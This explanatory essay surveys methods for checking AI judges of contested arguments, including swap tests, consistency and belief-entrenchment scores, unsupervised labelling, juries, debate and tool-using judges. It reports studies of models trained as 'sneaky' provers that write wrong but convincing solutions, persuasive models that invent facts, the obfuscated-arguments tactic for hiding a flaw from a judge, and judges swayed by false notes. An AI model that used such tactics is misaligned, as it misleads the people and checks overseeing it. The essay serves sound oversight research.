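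In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that the techniques that made language models more persuasive also tended to make their factual claims less accurate. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 models, and the models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, about 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

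This doesn't mean that people prefer falsehoods, since a model that has to produce many facts may run out of the ones it knows. But it is a problem for any rubric that gives marks for citing evidence, because a judge that doesn't check a statistic can't tell whether it was invented. The score then rewards a text for looking like a well-supported argument, which is worse than rewarding elegant sentences.

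### Does clear writing help readers find mistakes?

Much of what makes a text easy to read also makes it easy to check. If an essay says plainly that most surrogate mothers in a particular survey regretted their decision, anyone can check this against the survey. Nobody can show that an essay is wrong to say that surrogacy "problematises the affective horizon of maternity". Cooper and colleagues score this kind of clarity, and a judge who rewards it is not making a mistake.

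Experiments suggest that training can produce this useful kind of clarity, provided that it also rewards correct answers. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a much smaller model could verify. The model was rewarded for correct, convincing solutions in its "helpful" role and for wrong, convincing ones in its "sneaky" role. Both kinds of solution became more convincing as training went on, but people given little time got better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones.

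Clear writing also helps only if the reader is able and willing to check the argument. The Polish committee was not misled by GPT-4.1's well-written judgment because its members knew the law and read closely. A crowdworker with a four-turn excerpt, or a teacher with sixty essays to mark, is much more likely to rely on a first impression. Even experts can miss a short, plain falsehood, as two of the three raters did with the claim of a 1000 percent profit in the text about plastic bottles. Some features of fluent prose, such as a confident tone and smooth transitions, give even a careful reader nothing to check.

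## How can a reasonableness score be checked without an answer key?

Human ratings are only a limited check on a judge's reasonableness scores, because human raters are also swayed by good prose and conclusions they like. Several other checks don't require an agreed answer to the contested question, but each finds only some kinds of bad judging.

The differences are easier to see with two imaginary judges. One, the stylist, scores only the quality of the prose. The other, the partisan, assesses reasons well but adds two points out of ten whenever she likes the conclusion.

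### Borrowing questions that have answers

One way to test a judge is to give it arguments about questions that do have answers, count its mistakes, and expect a similar rate of mistakes on questions that don't. A well-designed test can catch a judge that is swayed by style. LLMBar, for example, includes pairs of responses in which one is correct and the other is wrong but superficially appealing. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), the best judge tested on LLMBar chose correctly 90 percent of the time.

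Applying that figure to essays on surrogacy assumes that the judge works the same way on both kinds of question, and it may not. A judge that can solve a mathematics problem can compare the answers and skip the reasoning, which it can't do with surrogacy. A partisan judge would also pass a mathematics test easily, because it has no side to favour there, but its bias could affect how it scores essays on contested questions.

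A judge that does well on one set of questions may not do well on another, even when both sets have reference answers. Yang and colleagues compared a very small judge, Qwen3-1.7B, with a much larger model from the same family, Qwen3-32B. The larger model was far more accurate on LLMBar (68 percent against 46), about as accurate on PandaLM, a broad set of comparisons (77 against 78), and apparently less accurate on a set of graded technical answers (53 against 60). A different judge came first on each of LLMBar, PandaLM and a sample of ordinary users' preferences.

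Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption more directly in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They trained a probe, a simple formula applied to a language model's internal activity, to recognise true statements about which of two numbers is larger. They then used the probe on harder material, along with several methods that need no answers.

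Although the probe was trained only on numbers, it separated malicious computer commands from safe ones well with the larger of two Llama models, but did much worse with the smaller one. When Canavan and colleagues asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly every method sorted the statements by political leaning instead. Just mentioning that a character agreed with one solution to a mathematics problem lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

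They also mixed mathematics solutions with political claims about what ought to be done. A sensible method would give confident scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the political claims. Some methods ranked the mathematics solutions well, but all of them scored the political claims about as confidently as the mathematics. A developer who checked only the mathematics would have missed this problem.

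The Llama models were old and had to answer without reasoning first, so current judges may do better. But the experiment shows why test questions should resemble the contested ones as closely as possible. Forecasts are a good source of such questions. Researchers could collect arguments written before an event, show them to a model whose training data ended before it, and see whether the arguments it rated highly had true conclusions more often. They would need hundreds of cases, because a good argument, such as the old one for the 3SUM hypothesis, can have a false conclusion. They would still have no test for questions of value, because no event settles those.

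### Swapping the sides

A swap test alters something that shouldn't affect the mark and checks whether the mark changes. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a version for models that write about politics. Testers send a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives, such as requests for a persuasive essay on each party's healthcare policy. A grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compares the two responses for depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score.

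The test used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed 97 percent of the time, Grok 4 96 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 95 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94 percent, GPT-5 89 percent and Llama 4 66 percent. Anthropic had an interest in the result and used its own model as the grader, so it repeated part of the grading with GPT-5. The two models agreed on 92 percent of pairs, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85 percent.

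The graders' results differed most for Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one response said only that the issue was complex and never made the case the user had asked for. Claude marked such pairs down. The graders had the same instructions, so they had interpreted "even-handed" differently.

*Clash of Languages* (2026) applies Anthropic's rubric across languages and reports that models' political neutrality shifts with the language of the prompt. One of its measures is how much more a model hedges when arguing against a position than when arguing for it. A judge that is fair in English may therefore need separate testing in other languages, such as Polish.

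These tests evaluate models as writers. To test a judge, we would reverse the conclusions of the essays it marks and keep the reasons as similar as possible. One essay might argue that the country should not legalise surrogacy because 60 percent of surrogate mothers in a survey of 400 regretted their decision. The other would argue that the country should legalise it because 60 percent were glad of their decision. This would expose the partisan, because she would score one essay two points higher than the other.

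A gap in scores on a single topic proves little, because a fair judge might know of other surveys that make one of the results less credible. A gap that favours the same political side on a hundred topics is much harder to excuse, especially if the testers invented matching evidence for both sides. With real essays, one side may sometimes have better evidence, and a judge that always gave both sides equal marks would be wrong in those cases.

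The stylist passes this test because the mirrored essays are equally well written. To catch him, we have to change the prose but keep the reasons the same. Yang and colleagues did something similar by adding harmless padding to responses. Their measure of bias towards longer text was 0.55 for the smallest judge and about 0.13 for the stronger MiniMax models. But padding is a crude substitute for eloquence, because a judge could ignore it and still give a higher score to an essay with a well-written opening paragraph.

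### A judge that agrees with itself

Swapping the order of two texts is easier, since it changes neither the reasons nor the prose. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a test called SAGE. It has 650 questions with six answers each, which makes 15 pairs per question. The judge compares every pair twice, once in each order, and SAGE records how often the two verdicts conflict. SAGE also measures circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, by counting the fewest verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking.

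Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were the most consistent of thirteen models from 2025 and earlier, but they still failed to keep a stable preference in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. People contradicted themselves on about a third of pairs in complex tasks. Asking the models to write their own rubric before judging reduced conflicts by 16 percent, which suggests that some of the inconsistency came from the models applying a different standard to each pair.

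Across the thirteen models, more consistent judges also tended to be more accurate on two benchmarks that have answer keys, with rank correlations of about 0.8 and 0.9. SAGE is therefore useful for ruling out bad judges, but it can't establish that a judge is good. A judge that always prefers the longer answer would get a perfect score because it never contradicts itself, and so would one that declares every pair a tie. The stylist and the partisan would too, if they applied their preferences consistently. The correlation might also weaken if developers trained judges to be consistent, because a judge can easily become consistent by adopting a fixed bad habit.

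### Changes of mind that someone could have predicted

Another check looks at how a reasoner's beliefs change as it thinks. It relies on a consequence of Bayes' rule, which the earlier example of the unreliable witness illustrates. The claim starts with a probability of 0.1, and there is a 0.26 chance that the witness will affirm it. If he does, the probability of the claim rises to about 0.31. If he doesn't, it falls to about 0.03. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, is exactly where we started:

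*0.26 × 0.308 + 0.74 × 0.027 = 0.10*

This holds for any evidence *E* and any claim *H*. The expected probability after we learn whether *E* is true is

*P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)*

The first term equals the probability that *H* and *E* are both true, and the second equals the probability that *H* is true and *E* is false. Together they cover every way *H* can be true, so they add up to *P(H)*. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

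A rational reasoner can sometimes predict the direction of her next change of mind, although people often summarise the rule by saying she can't. In the example, the probability will most likely fall, because the witness will probably not affirm the claim. But the likely fall is small and the unlikely rise is large, so the *average* change is zero. If the reasoner expected to become more confident on average, she would already have a reason to be more confident.

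He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the rule into a test that needs no answers. They record a model's belief before and after it reasons about many questions, then fit a straight line to the results:

*change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × belief before + error*

The Martingale Score is the slope, β₁. If the model follows Bayes' rule, the slope should be close to zero. A positive slope means the model tends to raise its probabilities more for claims it already found likely than for those it found unlikely. He et al. call this belief entrenchment.

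Suppose four reasoners consider the same four questions and start with the same beliefs:

| Belief before | Entrenched reasoner | Responsive reasoner | Reasoner who never updates | Reasoner who always drifts upwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| **Martingale Score** | **0.2** | **0** | **0** | **0** |

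The entrenched reasoner's beliefs change by −0.06, −0.02, +0.02 and +0.06. The starting beliefs average 0.5 and differ from that average by −0.3, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.3. Multiplying each difference by the matching change and adding the results gives 0.04. Dividing by the sum of the squared differences, 0.20, gives a score of 0.2.

A reasoner who never updates gets a perfect score of zero, because every change in the calculation is zero. He would be a terrible judge of arguments, since he could form his opinion of an essay from its title and ignore all its reasons. More generally, halving the size of every change halves the score, so a model can improve its score just by updating less.

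The reasoner whose confidence always drifts upwards also scores zero, even though his changes of mind are predictable. The drift appears in β₀, which the score leaves out. The score would therefore miss a judge that became steadily more favourable to every conclusion as it read, and catching this would require a separate check.

### Do language models entrench their beliefs?

He, Shirado and colleagues tested six models on three kinds of question: forecasts, whether a conference should accept a scientific paper, and disputes from r/ChangeMyView, an online forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The models reasoned step by step (chain of thought) or debated a copy of themselves. They were given no special instructions, told to think critically, or told to argue only for their existing belief.

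With chain of thought, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, question type and instructions. The three exceptions all involved papers and the instruction to argue only for the existing belief, which one would have expected to cause the most entrenchment. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for the value questions from r/ChangeMyView. At 0.103, a belief that starts at 0.9 gains about 0.04 more in one step of reasoning than a belief that starts at 0.5, and a chain of thought has many steps. Telling models to consider that they might be wrong barely changed the average (0.072, compared with 0.075 without instructions).

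These figures measure expressed beliefs. A separate model, usually GPT-4o, read each step of the reasoning as an independent observer and gave its own probability for the claim. The score therefore depends partly on how GPT-4o responds to one-sided text. Two people rated a small sample the same way, and their ratings correlated 0.88 and 0.72 with GPT-4o's, which is reassuring. Random errors in the first reading would push the score down, so they can't explain why nearly all the scores were positive.

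The outcomes of forecasts eventually become known, so He and colleagues could compare entrenchment with accuracy. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50 percent scores 0.25. On the fitted line for chain-of-thought forecasts, a set-up with no entrenchment has a Brier score slightly below 0.25, while one with a Martingale Score of 0.04 has a Brier score above 0.25, which is worse than always predicting 50 percent.

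He and colleagues describe this as entrenchment harming accuracy. Their evidence is an association between set-ups, which remained after they allowed for the model and the instructions. But a model that knows little about a question might both forecast badly and fall back on its first impression, without the entrenchment causing the bad forecast. They could not show the same link with accuracy for papers, possibly because acceptance decisions are noisy. Value questions had no answers to compare with, so any link with error there is an extrapolation. Entrenchment was worst on value questions with chain of thought, but worst on papers across all the set-ups, including debate.

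The effect of debate on entrenchment is unclear. He et al. conclude that debate reduces it, and most of the forecasting scores under debate were close to zero or negative. But debating models also changed their beliefs less, which automatically lowers the score. For papers, the score was higher under debate than under chain of thought in 13 of 18 set-ups.

An evaluator could adapt the test by asking a judge to mark each essay provisionally after the opening and again at the end. If essays with high provisional marks regularly gained more than the others, the judge would probably be letting its first impression affect how it read the reasons. The evaluator would also need to check that the marks moved at all, for instance by replacing an essay's reasons with bad ones.

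### Labels that support each other

Coherence can also produce the marks instead of testing them. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed at Anthropic and elsewhere, lets a language model label a whole set of examples without any human answers. It searches for the labels with the highest total score:

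*α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions*

Mutual predictability measures how confidently the model could guess each label from all the others, and α sets how much that counts. Labels contradict each other if, for example, essay A is labeled better than essay B and B is also labeled better than A. The search starts with a few random labels. It then labels one example at a time, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the new labels if the score rises. Early on, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, to avoid getting stuck with a bad start.

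The results were so good that Wen and colleagues suspected a mistake and repeated the work with different code. A model trained on ICM's labels correctly judged whether solutions to school mathematics problems were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for a model trained on the true answers. On common misconceptions, the figures were 91 and 92 percent. In choosing the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot responses, a model trained on ICM's labels agreed with a human majority 68 percent of the time, compared with 65.5 percent for a model trained on individual people's labels.

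ICM could label thousands of pairs of essays as more or less reasonable, but only by using a concept of reasonableness that the model already has and that stands out in the examples. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this limit with an invented reader who prefers poems that mention the sun. ICM did no better than chance at picking the poems this reader would like, because the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. If a rubric uses "reasonable" in an unusual sense, as Rawls did, ICM will probably miss it in the same way.

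It would be worse if the labels were consistent with each other but tracked something other than reasonableness. A model could also predict each label from the others if the labels tracked "well written" or "agrees with me". Canavan and colleagues tested a method related to ICM that needs less compute, and it was one of the methods that sorted politicians' statements by party when the task was about facts. Without the rule against contradictions, ICM nearly always gave every example in the chatbot comparisons the same label. The rule prevents that, but it can't distinguish a coherent set of labels for reasonableness from an equally coherent set for style.

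The theorems on coherence and truth give a reason to expect this. Agreement is strong evidence when it comes from independent sources, and here one model supplies all the labels. Wen and colleagues still want people to check whether the model has understood the concept as intended, which requires reading some of the essays.

### Several judges who make the same mistakes

Using several judges can make a verdict more reliable if their mistakes are independent. If three judges are each right 70 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right 78 percent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority will be right 70 percent of the time, no more often than a single judge.

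Yang and colleagues measured where LLM judges fall between these extremes. They built juries by asking the same model several times, and estimated the correlation between the jurors' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. On LLMBar, it was between 0.94 and 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and between 0.66 and 0.71 for the MiniMax models. Their formula for correlated jurors shows how little a jury then adds:

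| Number of jurors, each right 70 percent of the time | Unrelated errors | Error correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 70.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 70.6% |

The formula predicted the real juries' accuracy to within two percentage points. The usual assumption of independence was typically off by eight or nine.

Juries that mixed models from different companies also did worse than independent jurors would have. This matters for systems like SocraSynth, whose debates and panels of judges work as intended only if two models rarely share a false premise. In its main case study, all the debaters and judges were OpenAI models. Even models from different companies have learned from much the same text, so all of them could easily miss a widespread falsehood.

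A jury can smooth out random variation, and Feng and colleagues found that juries made judging up to 15 percent more consistent. But consistency doesn't show that the scores are right, since a jury of partisans from the same party would also be very consistent. High agreement between LLM graders, such as the 92 percent in Anthropic's political test, could mean that the rubric is clear or that the graders share a judging habit.

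The correlation between jurors' errors also can't be measured directly on contested questions. To find out whether jurors make the same mistakes, Yang and colleagues had to know which verdicts were wrong. For essays on surrogacy, we can measure only how often jurors agree. The safest approach is probably to choose a jury whose errors were least correlated on similar questions that have answers, but this again assumes that results carry over to contested ones.

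### Setting an opponent to find the flaws

In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for different answers and a less capable judge decides between them. The judge may not be able to find the flaw in an argument, but an able opponent has a strong incentive to point it out. For example, an opponent could show a judge who favors elegant writing exactly which statistic in an essay was made up.

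*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this on facts that few people know, such as whether there are safety concerns about mirror life, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules. The study aimed for about half of the judges to begin with a false general belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three short turns per side. Human judges chose the correct statement 41.3 percent of the time before the debate and 57.6 percent after it. When a single adviser argued for one answer, accuracy changed little, from 51.3 percent to 48.8 percent.

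That is encouraging, but the debate group started lower. Random guessing would have brought it to 50 percent, which accounts for more than half of the improvement. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy on those rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but the p-value was 1.0, so the data give no statistical support for the claim.

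Debate helped less when language models were the judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's seemed to fall from 85 to 79. Juries of models didn't significantly improve on single judges. In panels of similar models, jurors in the minority abandoned a correct answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. The pattern reversed in more varied panels, which is some reason to prefer them.

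*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its version of debate, one model proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem, and a critic says whether it agrees and why. Adding the critic helped the judge in three of five pairings of models, mostly by stopping it from accepting wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge reported the critic's objection without checking it.

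Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from one good critique. With little extra computation, an evaluator could have a separate model write the best objection to an essay before the judge marks it. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether this would work where no program can check the answer. Their judge could verify a critic's counterexample by running the code, but there is no code to run when a critic objects that an essay on surrogacy undervalues autonomy.

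### The flaw that nobody can find

Debate also has a theoretical weakness called the obfuscated-arguments problem. A dishonest debater may break a false claim into many smaller claims, only one of which is wrong, so that neither debater can feasibly find the wrong one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) compares this with factoring large numbers. A quick test can prove that a number is the product of smaller ones, but nobody knows a fast way to find them. Similarly, an honest opponent may know that there is a mistake but be unable to find it.

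If an argument has 100 steps and one is wrong, a judge who has time to check ten of them at random has a 10 percent chance of finding the mistake. An honest opponent can say only that there is a mistake somewhere, and the judge can't distinguish this from a dishonest opponent saying the same about a sound argument.

In the proposed solution, one debater divides the problem into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability instead of having to identify the false one. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), this extends debate to more kinds of problem, but the method's guarantees hold only on average and rely on a weaker definition of both debaters playing their best strategy.

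These proofs concern questions with a correct answer, where a judge can settle the smallest steps. An argument about surrogacy may end in a step that informed people dispute, such as "autonomy matters more than this risk". An opponent can still expose a missing witness or a contradiction in such an argument. If she finds no such flaw, that is weak evidence that none exists, particularly when the argument is long.

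### Letting the judge gather evidence

Many developers now give judges tools to run programs or search the web, so that they don't have to rely on what they read. A judge that looked up a survey cited in an essay would catch an invented figure, even in an elegant sentence. But Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) found in *Grounded but Not Immune* that judges may gather the right evidence and then disregard it.

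In one of Brown and colleagues' cases, an AI agent had to move 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge inspected the database, found all 200 rows and passed the work. Brown and colleagues then added a sentence saying that an expert had already reviewed the work and found some requirements unmet. The judge inspected the database again and still found all 200 rows, but failed the work.

Across four judges and five sets of tasks, a false note of this kind led judges to reverse up to 40 percent of their correct verdicts. Even a remark by someone who admitted to having only skimmed the work led them to reverse about 10 percent. In most of the Claude judges' failures, the judge stated the right conclusion in its own words and then deferred to the note. The two Claude judges also changed their verdicts more often when they investigated for longer. A long investigation therefore doesn't guarantee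 an independent verdict, though it may not be what made the judges do worse, since difficult cases may take longer and leave more room for doubt.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a warning not to defer to earlier reviews cut the share of correct verdicts that were overturned from 18 to 5 percent. But it also made correct notes less useful. They fixed 30 percent of the judge's mistakes without the warning and 12 percent with it.

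All these tasks had checkable answers, so Brown and colleagues could tell a harmful change from a helpful one. On a contested question, an expert's low opinion of an essay might reflect prejudice or a fault the judge missed. An evaluator can at least have the judge mark the essay before seeing anyone else's verdict, and ask the judge to name the new fault if it then changes the mark.
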